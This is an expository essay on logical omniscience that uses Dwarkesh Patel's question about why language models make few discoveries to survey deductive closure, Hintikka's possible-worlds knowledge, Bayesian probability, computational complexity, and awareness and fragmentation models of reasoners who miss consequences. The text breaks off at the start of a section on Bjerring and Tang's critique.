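# Logical omniscience and the connections that people and AI systems miss

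## The question and the terms it needs

Logical omniscience, an idealisation used in logic and philosophy, is the property of knowing everything that follows from what one knows. A logically omniscient person who learned the rules of chess would know at once whether White can force a win, because the answer follows from the rules. No actual person is like this. People go for years without drawing conclusions that the facts they know support, or noticing that concepts they know are related. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make the subject newly interesting because companies train them on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. If people missed connections only because they knew too little, these models should miss very few.

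### An exchange about missing discoveries

The question in its current form comes from *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, observed that language models have more or less "the entire corpus of human knowledge memorized", and asked why they had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and would see a cure in that connection.

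Amodei admitted that he had no real answer. He said the models had ordinary creativity, enough to write a sonnet in the style of the novelist Cormac McCarthy, and could draw the connections that an ordinary person would. Discovery in biology depends on knowing a great many things, he said, and the models of 2023 had that knowledge but were not quite skilled enough at putting it together, though he thought they were close.

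In February 2025 the Marginal Revolution blog post *Dwarkesh's Question* reprinted the question and noted that, according to Patel, nobody had given him a good answer. The post also recalled its author's 2023 quip that the models had probably made such connections and people just hadn't asked for them, but by 2025 the author was less sure.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave Patel a different kind of answer in April 2025, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. He said that humans cannot do this either. His example was the English words "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps". Most speakers know all four but never think about them together until an etymological dictionary traces them to an old root meaning something like luck. The link then looks obvious. Alexander described the difference as "figuring out versus checking", and said that somebody has to "shove it in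 your face" before you start making the connection. The essayist Gwern relies on the same asymmetry in *LLM Daydreaming* when he remarks that laughing at a pun is easier than making one.

Patel granted that people are not logically omniscient, since the number of possible combinations explodes, but he did not accept that they are as helpless as Alexander's example suggests. He had already mentioned a researcher who linked magnesium deficiency to migraine, and he now added David Anthony, author of *The Horse, the Wheel, and Language*. As Patel tells it, Anthony noticed that languages across India and Europe share words for things like "wheel" and "cart", technologies only about 6,000 years old. Anthony concluded that the languages descend at least in part from those of a single group, roughly a decade before genetic evidence pointed to the same people. Patel argued that if humans can make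 such connections with a human-sized memory, the models' failure to do so should count against them.

Alexander replied that Anthony was a genius who had thought about the problem for years, and who had probably heard a few Indian words and a few European words "at the same time" at some point and seen the connection. Alexander presented this as a guess, and it would be hard to refute, because anyone who compares two vocabularies must at some moment have words from both in mind. But his reply usefully shifts the discussion from how much a reasoner has in memory, which Patel had asked about, to which items in memory the reasoner ever considers together.

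Patel's premise described the models of 2023. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro has since produced a solution to one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems, and specialists in the area have praised the solution. That weakens the claim that models discover nothing, but it doesn't explain why any reasoner, human or artificial, overlooks connections among information it already has.

### Closure, and reasoners who fall short of it

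Both men used terms from logic loosely, as people do in conversation. The terms have stricter meanings, and the difference matters to the argument.

A set of beliefs Γ has deductive closure, or is deductively closed, if it contains everything that one can deduce from it, so that whenever Γ ⊢ φ (the sentence φ is deducible from Γ), φ is a member of Γ. For example, a set containing only the beliefs that the pharmacy closes on public holidays and that Monday is a public holiday is not closed, because "the pharmacy closes on Monday" follows from them and is missing. If we add that sentence, the set is still not closed, because "the pharmacy closes on Monday or it is raining in Lima" also follows. Since endless further sentences of this kind follow from any set of beliefs, no finite list of beliefs is closed.

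A logically omniscient reasoner's knowledge or beliefs include everything that follows logically from them. Such a reasoner also knows every logical truth, since a logical truth follows from any premises.

The person in the example is more likely to go to the pharmacy on Monday to collect a prescription and find the door locked. She had all the information she needed, and the deduction takes one step, but she never thought about the holiday and the pharmacy together. Like everyone else, and like any program running on a real computer, she is a bounded reasoner, meaning one with limited time, memory and attention.

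The bounds are tight even for pairs of words. Suppose an adult knows 20,000 English words. These form about 200 million pairs, and considering one every second, without sleeping, would take more than six years. There are about 1.3 trillion sets of three words, which would take some 42,000 years at the same pace, and Alexander's example is a set of four. A listener raised this difficulty in a question to Patel for the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AMA* (2025). He described the models' trouble as "some sort of combinatorial attention challenge" and asked whether larger models or models that reason at length would overcome it. A computer can check pairs much faster than a person, but the number of combinations grows so quickly with their size that speed alone would let it get through only slightly larger sets.

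### Consequences and plausible connections

Alexander's example does not illustrate a failure of logical omniscience. A logically omniscient speaker would know that "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps" all contain the letters h-a-p, because that follows from their spelling. But even perfect knowledge of the four words does not entail that they share an origin. Many words look related but have different origins, as Alexander himself pointed out with "isle" and "island".

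A shared root is a plausible connection, meaning a link that the known facts suggest but do not entail. Someone who noticed the resemblance would have a hypothesis, and would need old texts and the regular patterns of sound change to test it. Logical omniscience would not help a reasoner who knew only the words. A logically omniscient reasoner who also knew all of that evidence, and sound rules for weighing it, could work out how strongly it supports the hypothesis.

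Medical connections of the kind Patel hoped for are mostly of this type too. If two conditions produce the same symptom, a treatment for one might or might not relieve the other, and we can find out only by running a trial. His example of Anthony mixes the two kinds of link. If the Indian and European words for "wheel" descend from one word in one parent language, and nobody had wheels before about 6,000 years ago, then it nearly follows that people were still speaking the parent language when wheels arrived. But the claim that the words were inherited is a plausible connection that linguists have to argue for, because languages might have borrowed the word from one another.

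So a lack of logical omniscience doesn't fully explain why people or models make few discoveries. A reasoner with perfect deduction would still have to think up hypotheses and test them. In the examples of the pharmacy and the four words, the failure happens at an earlier step, when somebody has the relevant items in memory but does not consider them together.

### How a link goes unseen

That step can fail, and so can later ones. A retrieval failure occurs when the reasoner has stored the pieces but never brings them together, as in the locked pharmacy case.

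A derivation failure occurs when a person or AI system has brought together the facts needed for a conclusion, but drawing it is too hard or takes too much work. Someone who can do long division has everything he needs to work out whether 8,633 is prime, but most people would give up well before discovering that it equals 89 times 97.

In a recognition failure, the reasoner could easily draw a conclusion, or has already drawn it, but does not notice that it matters. A man adding up his bank statement may include two identical payments to the same shop on the same day, get the total right, and not wonder whether the shop charged him twice.

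These failures can look identical from outside, since in each case the person does not make the link. A tester can tell them apart by first showing the person both pieces. If the person then sees the link at once, the problem was retrieval. If not, the tester asks directly whether the link holds. Someone who can answer, but would not have raised the question unprompted, has a recognition failure, and someone who still cannot answer has a derivation failure.

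The proposed explanations for the models' record differ along these lines. Amodei's account, that the models know enough but lack the skill to put it together, mainly describes derivation failure. Gwern reports that models given the right hints come tantalisingly close to real insight. If he is right, much of the trouble lies in retrieval, because a hint supplies the pairing that the model did not produce unaided. But this is an informal impression, and a hint can also give away part of the answer. The joke on Marginal Revolution that nobody had asked the models also fits a retrieval failure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress who took part in the April 2025 conversation, suspected that training had never much rewarded making connections, which could produce any of these failures.

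### Co-activation

Two items are co-activated when both are active at once, either in a person's working memory (the few things someone is holding in mind at the moment) or in the text a model is processing. Alexander's reply about Anthony amounts to the general claim that bounded reasoners connect two concepts only when the two are co-activated. Whether that is true, and how much it would explain, depends on two separate questions.

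One question is whether co-activation is necessary. In a weak sense it almost has to be, since wondering whether A is related to B already involves thinking of both. The more interesting question is whether some process can find the link before the two items have appeared together in working memory or on a page. Alexander's remark about shoving it in your face goes further and implies that the prompt has to come from outside. Everyday experience counts against that. Gwern collects thoughts that surface with no visible prompt, such as the pun that one can buy kohl at Kohl's (an American department store), or the realisation, decades late, that a girl at a college party had been flirting. He speculates, without offering experimental evidence, that the brain may keep drawing pairs of memories and testing them below awareness, with only the interesting results reaching consciousness. If he is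 right, the two items are still activated together, but neither the thinker nor an experimenter can easily observe it.

The other question is whether co-activation, having both ideas in mind at once, is enough for someone to notice the connection between them. Someone filling in a crossword may write "happen" across and "perhaps" down, see the letters they share, and move on without noticing that both words come from "hap", meaning chance. Two chess players can look at the same position and only one of them finds the winning move. These examples show that having the pieces in mind doesn't guarantee that someone will connect them, but they don't show how often people fail to do so or which kinds of connection they miss.

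If co-activation were nearly sufficient, a reasoner with a vast memory would need little more than a good way to choose which items to consider together. Alexander imagined a program that would do this by having a model compare words in bulk. If co-activation is far from sufficient, such a program would produce many good pairs but fail to do anything with them.

### What a language model has in view

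In a language model, the long-term store is the weights, a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A fact such as the capital of France is spread across many of these numbers, which also contribute to other facts, whereas a database would give it its own entry.

The model's context consists of the user's question, any documents that come with it, and whatever the model has written so far. The model uses the context and its weights to compute a likely next word or piece of a word, adds that to the context, and repeats. The weights normally stay fixed throughout. Gwern calls such models frozen and compares them to people with amnesia, because nothing they work out in one conversation carries over to the next unless somebody saves it.

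Information is in context if it appears in the text the model is processing, and out of context if the model has it only from training. A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they answer, can bring an out-of-context fact into context. If a model answering a question about migraine writes a sentence about magnesium, that sentence becomes part of the context, and every later step can use it directly.

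An observer can check for co-activation in a model by reading its context, but can't inspect a person's working memory this way. The check covers only the text, but a network might also combine two facts in its internal calculations when neither appears there. Finding out whether that happens requires experiments.

This picture also makes what Patel asks about somewhat less surprising. The claim that a model has memorised most of human knowledge is about its weights. When the model answers a question about migraine, its context may contain nothing about magnesium. Similarly, a doctor who learned about both at medical school can see a patient with migraine and never think of magnesium.

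## Why standard models of knowledge grant every consequence

The woman who walked to the locked pharmacy knew two facts but never considered them together. The standard formal theory of knowledge cannot describe her mistake. On that theory, anyone who knows that the pharmacy closes on public holidays, and that Monday is one, also knows that it closes on Monday. This follows from the way logicians define knowledge, not from an added assumption that people are unusually clever.

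In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka defined knowledge in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. A person's information rules out some worlds, and she knows a proposition when it is true in every world that remains.

### A model with four worlds

Suppose that only four worlds need considering:

| World | Monday | Pharmacy on Monday | Weather in Lima |
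|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | public holiday | closed | rain |
| 2 | public holiday | closed | dry |
| 3 | public holiday | open | dry |
| 4 | ordinary day | open | dry |

The woman knows that the pharmacy closes on public holidays, which rules out world 3. She knows that Monday is a public holiday, which rules out world 4. Worlds 1 and 2 remain, and the pharmacy is closed in both, so by Hintikka's definition she knows that it is closed. She doesn't know whether it is raining in Lima, because it rains in world 1 and not in world 2. In this model, she can therefore be ignorant only of matters that her information leaves open.

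The result holds in general. Let E be the set of worlds compatible with a person's information, and |p| the set of worlds where p is true. She knows p when E ⊆ |p|, that is, when every world in E is also in |p|. If p entails q, no world makes p true and q false, so |p| ⊆ |q|. If she knows p, then E ⊆ |p| ⊆ |q|, and she also knows q. If she knows many premises, E lies inside the set for each of them and so inside their overlap. That overlap lies inside the set for anything the premises jointly entail, so she knows that too. Her knowledge therefore has deductive closure, however many steps the deduction takes.

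Logical truths come free. They are true in every world, so they are true in every world in E, whatever E happens to be.

She also knows everything equivalent to what she knows, since equivalent sentences are true in exactly the same worlds. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. William III, who ruled England in the 1690s, knew that England could avoid war with France. That sentence is equivalent to "England can avoid war with France, and either it can avoid nuclear war with France or it can't", because the added part is true in every world. On Hintikka's definition, William knew the longer sentence too, although he had no concept of nuclear war.

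Logicians usually add conditions on which worlds count as compatible. In a theory of knowledge, for instance, the actual world must be one of them, because nobody can know a falsehood. *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?* (Parikh, 2007) lists the usual conditions for knowledge and for belief, but its derivation of closure uses none of them, so changing the conditions won't remove the result.

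The problem lies in E itself, because the woman's two facts enter the model only by removing worlds. The model then contains no separate items that she could fail to bring together, so it cannot represent a retrieval failure. It also cannot represent a derivation failure, because drawing a conclusion removes no further worlds.

That makes it hard to see what anyone gains by deduction. Parikh traces the puzzle back to Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates asks a slave boy how to double the area of a square whose side is two. The boy guesses a side of four, then three. Under further questioning, he agrees that the new side should be as long as the original square's diagonal, and Socrates concludes that the boy had the answer in him all along. But then the boy should not have needed the questions.

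Parikh allows for omniscience on a small scale. He imagines Jill, who considers three sentences and has narrowed the possibilities to two combinations of true and false. She can find out whether she is committed to any compound of the three sentences by testing it against both combinations. Parikh stresses that she has to do this calculation, whereas under Hintikka's definition she knows the answer before she starts.

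### The same result for probability

The same problem arises if we replace knowledge with degrees of confidence. In the standard Bayesian theory, a person spreads a total weight of 1 over the possible worlds, and the probability of p is the combined weight of the worlds where p is true. A logical truth is true in every world, so it gets probability 1. If p entails q, then q is true in every world where p is true, so q must be at least as probable as p.

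Consider the digit in the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal place of pi, which nobody has computed. Someone who had to bet on it would sensibly give each of the ten digits a probability of 1/10. But the definition of pi and the laws of arithmetic already settle the matter. If the digit is in fact 7, then anyone certain of those laws must give probability 1 to 7 and probability 0 to everything else. Only a lucky guess or an impossible calculation would meet this standard. (Logical induction, a more recent theory, tries to say how a reasoner should assign such probabilities before the calculation is done.)

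Bayesians often defend their rules by pointing out that people who break them can lose money whatever happens. In Parikh's example, Carol assigns probability 0.3 to X, 0.3 to Y and 0.8 to "X or Y", though the last figure should be at most 0.6. An opponent who bets at her odds, putting $3 on X, $3 on Y and $2 against "X or Y", makes a profit either way. If neither event happens, he wins $8 and loses $6. If at least one happens, he wins at least $7 and loses at most $5.

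The opponent can exploit Carol with simple addition. To exploit someone who assigns probability 1/10 to each possible value of a digit of pi, he would have to compute that digit, which he can't do. The threat of certain loss is therefore a good reason to keep simple sums consistent, but it does little to justify demanding omniscience.

People break the entailment rule even when applying it requires no difficult calculation. Parikh recounts an experiment that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described in his Nobel lecture. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student concerned with social justice, and judged how probable various statements about her were. Most respondents (89 per cent) rated "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller", although the first entails the second. Some of them may have taken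 "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist. The rest made the error even though both statements were on the same list, so co-activation was not enough to prevent it.

### What meeting the standard would cost

For sentences built with "and", "or", "not" and "if", someone trying to meet the definition could use a truth table to check whether a conclusion follows. The table has a row for every combination of true and false, and the conclusion follows if it is true on every row where all the premises are true. The table has four rows for two independent propositions, 1,024 for ten, and 2ⁿ for n.

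In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak estimated how few beliefs it takes to make a truth table too large to check. He imagined a computer that checks one row in the time light takes to cross a proton and runs for 20 billion years, which he took as the age of the universe. It could not finish the table for 138 independent beliefs. The arithmetic is correct. Light crosses a proton in about 5.6 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, so the computer would check around 10⁴¹ rows, and the table has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. With the current estimate of 13.8 billion years, 136 beliefs would be too many.

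Better methods than truth tables may exist, but most experts think that none is fast in every case. The reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, is that deciding whether a formula is true on every row, the validity problem for propositional logic, is coNP-complete. A problem belongs to the class coNP if a "no" answer can always be confirmed quickly. Here, a single row where the formula is false is enough. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Computer scientists count a method as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. A fast method for validity would also give fast methods for thousands of problems in scheduling, logistics and circuit design for which nobody has found one.

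This is a claim about the worst case, and some kinds of reasoning take much less computation. If all of a reasoner's beliefs are plain facts or rules of the form "if A and B, then C", checking whether another fact follows takes only polynomial time. The pharmacy problem is of this kind, so the computational difficulty of logic cannot explain the woman's wasted trip.

How hard a consequence is to derive also depends on the method used. The pigeonhole principle states that if 1,001 pigeons occupy 1,000 holes, at least two must share a hole. Most people see this at once. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that when the principle was written as a propositional formula, the solvers of the time would try one arrangement of pigeons after another without reaching the general reason why all of them fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia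 of Philosophy, Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest proofs of this principle in resolution, the proof method behind many automated theorem-provers, grow exponentially with the number of holes. Two years later Samuel Buss showed that a standard textbook proof system has proofs of polynomial size. A reasoner's failure to derive a conclusion may therefore be due more to its method than to the conclusion itself.

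No computer, however fast, can be omniscient about first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some". Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every first-order sentence, whether it is valid. A program can print the valid sentences one after another, and each will eventually appear. But if a sentence has not appeared yet, there is no general way to tell whether it is invalid or will appear later.

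Comparing concepts without deducing anything poses a different computational problem, because there are so many combinations to check. With 50,000 concepts instead of the 20,000 words considered earlier, there are about 1.25 billion pairs and about 21 trillion triples. Checking one pair a second would take about 40 years. A machine that made a billion comparisons a second would finish the pairs in just over a second and the triples in about six hours, but sets of five would take more than 80,000 years.

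Comparing every pair is therefore far easier for a computer than computing a deductive closure. But a useful comparison will probably take longer than a billionth of a second. Judging whether magnesium has anything to do with migraine may require reading several papers, and there are more than a billion pairs to judge.

### Reasons for keeping the idealisation

Researchers use Hintikka's definition as an idealization, not as a description of real people. Thomason (2016), in *Remarks on the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, observes that scientists keep a theory with known limitations until they have something better, and that psychologists often make good progress by assuming that the mind finds nearly optimal solutions. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, say that omniscience is not always a problem. Assuming that players can work out what follows does little harm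 to a model of who has seen which cards in a simple game.

In other cases, such as Thomason's example of encryption, the assumption makes the model useless. Some widely used systems protect messages because an eavesdropper can't factor a very large number in any reasonable time, even though its factors follow from the number and the rules of arithmetic. A logically omniscient eavesdropper would know the factors and could read the messages. Anyone explaining why the system is secure has to distinguish between having information and being able to use it.

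Some philosophers treat closure as a norm, holding that people ideally should believe all the consequences of their beliefs, even though they don't. Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, argues that this confuses logic with reasoning. Logic is about what follows from what, while reasoning is a procedure for changing one's beliefs, which can mean giving some up. Suppose I believe that the shop is open and that its lights are on whenever it is open, and then I see that the lights are off. I should drop one of my two earlier beliefs rather than conclude that the lights are on.

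Closure can also lead to false beliefs. One hundred independent beliefs, each 99 per cent likely to be true, have only about a 37 per cent chance of all being true, so someone who accepts their conjunction is probably wrong. Harman points out that a sensible person believes that at least one of her beliefs is false, which makes her beliefs inconsistent. In classical logic everything follows from an inconsistency, so if she drew every consequence of her beliefs, she would believe everything. Parikh jokes that we should be thankful that we are not logically omniscient.

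Harman's best-known objection is that a finite mind shouldn't fill itself with trivialities. Endless sentences like "the pharmacy closes on Monday or it is raining in Lima" follow from what the woman believes. Harman thinks collecting them would be irrational because it would waste time and leave no room for anything else. His *Change in View* (1986) replaces closure with the more modest principle that one can have a reason to believe something because one's beliefs immediately imply it.

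*In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) argues against Harman's principle of avoiding clutter, and *Harman's hardness arguments* (Millgram, 1991) warns against concluding that one way of revising beliefs must be rational because the rival way is too hard. Millgram has a point about difficult conclusions. A chess player who overlooks a checkmate because the search was too long has still made a bad move. But the objection about clutter does not rest on difficulty, because the sentence about Lima is useless even though it takes no effort to infer.

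Harman's argument doesn't provide a way to tell clutter from the conclusions a person needs. For example, the pharmacy's closing on Monday matters to a woman who is collecting a prescription. Under a better norm, people would draw the consequences that matter to them, but they often can't tell which ones matter until they have drawn them.

Another defense of closure is that people know the consequences implicitly. This has some merit. Harman notes that you believe that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002 even if you have never considered it. Aaronson gives the example of a four-year-old who couldn't tell you that addition is commutative but wouldn't expect a stack of books to get taller if she shuffled them.

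The problem is that implicit knowledge comes in degrees. Aaronson observes that you have probably come across the fact that 91 is not prime but may need a while to recall it, whereas you can immediately agree that 83,190 is not prime, though you have probably never come across that fact. Harman accepts that there are degrees, and says in *Change in View* that implicit belief is a matter of how easily and automatically you can infer something from your explicit beliefs. By that measure, you implicitly believe that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, but knowing the rules of arithmetic does not mean you implicitly believe Fermat's Last Theorem. Calling every consequence "implicit" repeats Hintikka's result without explaining why the woman went to the pharmacy.

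The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts that, in a sense, people know what they fail to see. In a blog post, *Logical omniscience*, he imagines making a chess move that lets his opponent force checkmate in two. A friend could explain the mistake one possible move at a time without telling him anything new. He already knew where the bishop could go and what replies he would have, but he failed to access that knowledge. He would also understand every word of the explanation, so his mistake doesn't fit a suggestion Schwarz considers, that people who seem ignorant of a necessary truth are really ignorant about words. That suggestion does fit someone who doesn't know what "dodecahedron" means.

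Schwarz concludes that a theory of such failures has to explain how people store and retrieve information. Formal repairs to the standard theory, such as impossible worlds, an awareness requirement, or the fragmentation of belief into separate bodies, can allow a person to miss a consequence. But he thinks they don't yet explain why people combine two or three facts easily and fail with seven or eight. The pharmacy case is hard to explain by the number of facts alone, since it involves just two.

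A different defence borrows from linguistics the distinction between speakers' competence in their language and their performance, which includes slips. Perhaps people are likewise competent logicians who get distracted. Parikh reports another of Kahneman's examples that fits this view. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Half of a group of Princeton students (47 of 93) and 56 per cent of a group at the University of Michigan (164 of 293) gave the wrong price for the ball. The right answer is 5 cents. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. Presumably all these students could have done the sum if they had checked.

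Someone who never made careless mistakes of this kind would still be far from omniscient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some numbers of about 400 digits can't be factored by anyone, and probably won't be with any combination of existing computers and algorithms. Distraction doesn't explain this failure, because no human has ever had the competence to factor these numbers.

### Knowing an answer and knowing how to find it

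Aaronson suggests starting from what a person can work out in a reasonable time, and uses an example from Stalnaker. If someone asks you whether 43 × 37 = 1591, you can check it quickly, since (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1600 − 9. If someone asks you for the prime factors of 1591 instead, you may have to try one prime after another, and the first eleven will fail before you reach 37. Yet the two answers contain the same information, so on Hintikka's definition you cannot know one without knowing the other.

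Aaronson proposes that knowing an answer often means having a fast method for a family of similar questions. You know a quick way to multiply any two numbers, but no one knows a quick way to factor any given number on an ordinary computer. This is the asymmetry between checking and figuring out that Scott Alexander described with his four words, although with factoring the answer follows strictly from the question.

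Being able to combine computations doesn't bring closure back. If you know how to compute f and how to compute g, you presumably know how to apply one to the result of the other, but repeating this step won't let you compute everything, as the computer scientist Alan Cobham found in 1965. He started with simple functions such as addition and multiplication, and allowed new ones to be built by feeding the output of one into another or by repeating a function under limits on how large the results can grow. These rules generate exactly the functions that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. They exclude exponentiation, because its results can be too long even to write down in that time. A reasoner could know how to compute every function the rules generate and still be unable to compute functions that take exponentially long.

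The proposal applies to unlimited families of questions, and Parikh doubts that it helps with single ones. Nobody knows whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as Goldbach conjectured. If the conjecture is true, some sound formal system has it as an axiom, and its proof in that system is one line long. So the question's difficulty can't just be the length of its shortest proof. Aaronson concedes something similar about chess. On boards of unlimited size, perfect play provably requires exponential time. On an ordinary board it requires perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps. No player will ever complete that many, but in the theory, a fixed number of steps is no obstacle. He replies that results about unlimited families usually track practical difficulty, but he also says that complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience.

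Aaronson raises another objection that bears more directly on missed connections. Every question belongs to many families. The question of whether 432,150 is composite (has factors other than 1 and itself) belongs to a family that people find hard, whether a given large number is composite, and to a very easy one, whether a large number ending in 0 is composite. To answer it, he says, a person needs a fast method for some family that includes the question, and must also recognise that the question belongs to that family. Someone who learned at primary school that numbers ending in 0 are divisible by 10 may still fail to apply that rule to 432,150 and start dividing it by 7.

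## Formal models of reasoners who miss consequences

A person looking for a factor of 432,150 who tries 7 before she thinks of the last digit has information that she isn't using. Hintikka's 1962 semantics cannot describe her, because it represents information only as ruling out possible worlds. Logicians and philosophers have since proposed several repairs. A repair should not make people logically omniscient again, but it also should not make them so bad at logic that they could believe it is sunny and windy without believing that it is sunny.

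### Awareness

Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, proposed that a person must be aware of a concept before she can have beliefs about it. They built on the computer scientist Hector Levesque's distinction between implicit belief, which is deductively closed as in Hintikka's theory, and explicit belief, which need not be. In the full version (1988), they stress that the problem of omniscience has several sources.

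The model gives each world w a set A(w) of the sentences that the person is aware of there. She explicitly knows φ if φ is true in every world compatible with her information and φ is in A(w). If only the first condition holds, she knows φ implicitly.

In the example of the woman at the locked pharmacy, let H be "Monday is a public holiday" and C be "the pharmacy closes on Monday". Two worlds are compatible with her information, and H, "if H then C" and C are true in both, so she implicitly knows all three. Suppose her awareness set contains H and "if H then C" but not C. Then she explicitly knows the two premises but not the conclusion, so closure fails after a single inference, as it did when she set out to collect her prescription.

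But we left C out of the set only because we already knew that she would make the trip. We could describe anybody this way. Halpern and Pucella review a theorem that for any finite list of sentences, there is an awareness model in which the person knows exactly the sentences on the list. In this model, she considers no worlds possible, and her awareness set is the list. Every sentence is trivially true in all the worlds she considers possible, since there are none, so she knows every sentence in her awareness set. The list could include "it is sunny and windy" and leave out "it is sunny". If we require her to consider at least one world possible, the sentences she knows must be consistent with one another, but there is still no particular sentence that she must know.

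One reply is to restrict the awareness set. In a version called propositional awareness, someone is aware of a complex sentence exactly when she is aware of every simple sentence in it. This rules out the strange list about the weather, but it also means the model can't represent someone missing the conclusion in the pharmacy example. "If H then C" contains C, so if she is aware of the rule, she is aware of the conclusion and explicitly knows it.

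*A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness* (Lorini and Song, 2022) answers the charge of arbitrariness by computing awareness from a belief base, which is a list of the sentences a person explicitly believes. She is aware of a simple sentence if it occurs anywhere in the list, and she implicitly believes whatever is true in every situation that makes the whole list true. (People can also share some background information, which limits the situations that count.) If the woman's list contains H and "if H then C", she is aware of C and implicitly believes it, but doesn't explicitly believe it, because C is not itself an item on the list.

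That is a reasonable description of her, but awareness no longer explains why she misses C, since she was aware of C all along. In the model, she misses it because nobody has added it to the list. Lorini and Song include an operation for adding a sentence to one person's base, but whoever uses the logic still has to decide which sentence to add and when.

Halpern and Pucella also describe a repair called algorithmic knowledge, which comes closer to explaining why someone misses a consequence. Here a person knows φ if an algorithm, given φ, returns "Yes". It can also return "No" or "?". For example, an eavesdropper's algorithm that tries only small divisors will return "?" when asked whether a particular 300-digit number is a factor of the key. The algorithm's limit then explains why the eavesdropper doesn't know the answer. We can often state the algorithm that a computer program uses, but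 we usually can't do this for a person, and if we may choose any algorithm we like, we can again produce any list of known sentences.

### Fragments of a mind

Fagin and Halpern's 1985 paper contains another logic, which treats a person as a "society of minds", each with its own cluster of beliefs. The philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed a similar idea in the early 1980s. Their view, known as fragmentation, is that a mind holds separate bodies of belief, each available for some purposes but not others.

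*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* quotes Lewis's example of a mistake of his own. He once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that a nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were about parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. According to Lewis, different beliefs guided him in different situations, and at first they never all guided him at once. When they finally did, he changed his mind and concluded that both ran roughly northeast-southwest.

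Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give an example that involves no contradiction. Two people are working on a crossword and need a word with four blanks followed by the letters MT. Both know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it, but only one of them fills in the blanks. Yet if someone asks the other solver whether "dreamt" is an English word ending in MT, she can say yes immediately, and she could use the word correctly in an essay.

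Elga and Rayo describe her with what they call an access table. Each row pairs a condition with a probability function, which records the information available to her in that condition. The probability that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling is high in the row for working on the puzzle with "dreamt" in mind, and low in the row for working on it without "dreamt" in mind. In each condition, she does whatever has the highest expected utility according to the row for that condition.

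Elga and Rayo argue that a person's beliefs depend on how she would behave across the whole table, not on a single row. On their view, the low probability in one row doesn't mean that the stuck solver doubts that "dreamt" is a word, because in most situations she would behave like someone who knows it.

This is a clear case of retrieval failure, and it shows the same difference between figuring out an answer and checking it as Alexander's four words. Mentioning "dreamt" moves the solver from one row of the table to the other, but the table doesn't explain why the clue didn't. Part of the reason, which Elga and Rayo draw from Cherniak's work on memory, is that a mind with a large memory has to search it quickly and can't search all of it. Schwarz suggests that the relevant part of memory may also be poorly indexed. For example, a solver who can easily find words by their meaning may have no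 quick way to find them by their last two letters.

A modeller could also invent a new row for every success and failure. Elga and Rayo accept that a table with such overly specific conditions could become a mere list of what someone does. They want conditions specific enough to capture the person's rational behaviour but general enough to describe it systematically.

### Thinking as a change of attention

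Elga and Rayo developed their tables to repair decision theory. In their example, Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Dr Watson solves a hard logic puzzle within seconds. The answer is on a note that Watson could read with a little effort, so he should read it. But standard Bayesian theory gives every logical truth probability 1, so on that theory Watson is already certain of the answer and would gain nothing from the note.

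We might simply let Watson assign any probabilities he likes to sentences. Then he could be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, which is irrational if he understands "and". So we might require him to respect obvious entailments only. That doesn't work either. Suppose each sentence in the series A₁, A₂, ..., Aₙ obviously entails the next. If his confidence q respects each step, then

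q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ ... ≤ q(Aₙ),

and so q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ). He has to respect the entailment from the first sentence to the last, even if a proof that long would defeat most logicians.

Access tables avoid this by spreading the obvious steps over different rows. Elga and Rayo require Watson to have, in each condition, the right information about how "and", "or" and "not" apply to the sentences he is attending to. He doesn't need to have all of this information in any single condition.

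They use a bet to show how he could then work something out. Moriarty's associate offers Watson £100 for a £5 stake if a complicated sentence about sun and wind is true:

((S & ¬W) ∨ S) & (¬(W & S) & ((S & W) ∨ W)).

At first Watson thinks the sentence might be true. Then he looks at its parts. The first bracket, "sunny and not windy, or sunny", is true exactly when it is sunny. The last bracket is true exactly when it is windy. The part between them is true exactly when it is not both. As Watson considers each part, he updates every row of his table, and by the end he gives the sentence probability 0 and declines the bet.

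Each step is easy once Watson attends to the right parts, so a long deduction becomes a series of co-activations. If that is how people reason, some derivation failures consist of many small retrieval failures. But Elga and Rayo call their account a toy model, and for simplicity they give Watson a perfect memory. Someone doing the same exercise in their head could forget the first result before reaching the last.

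### Omniscience inside a fragment

*Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang, 2023) is the most detailed critique of fragmentation. It focuses on Stalnaker's version, which combines fragments with an appeal to ignorance about words.

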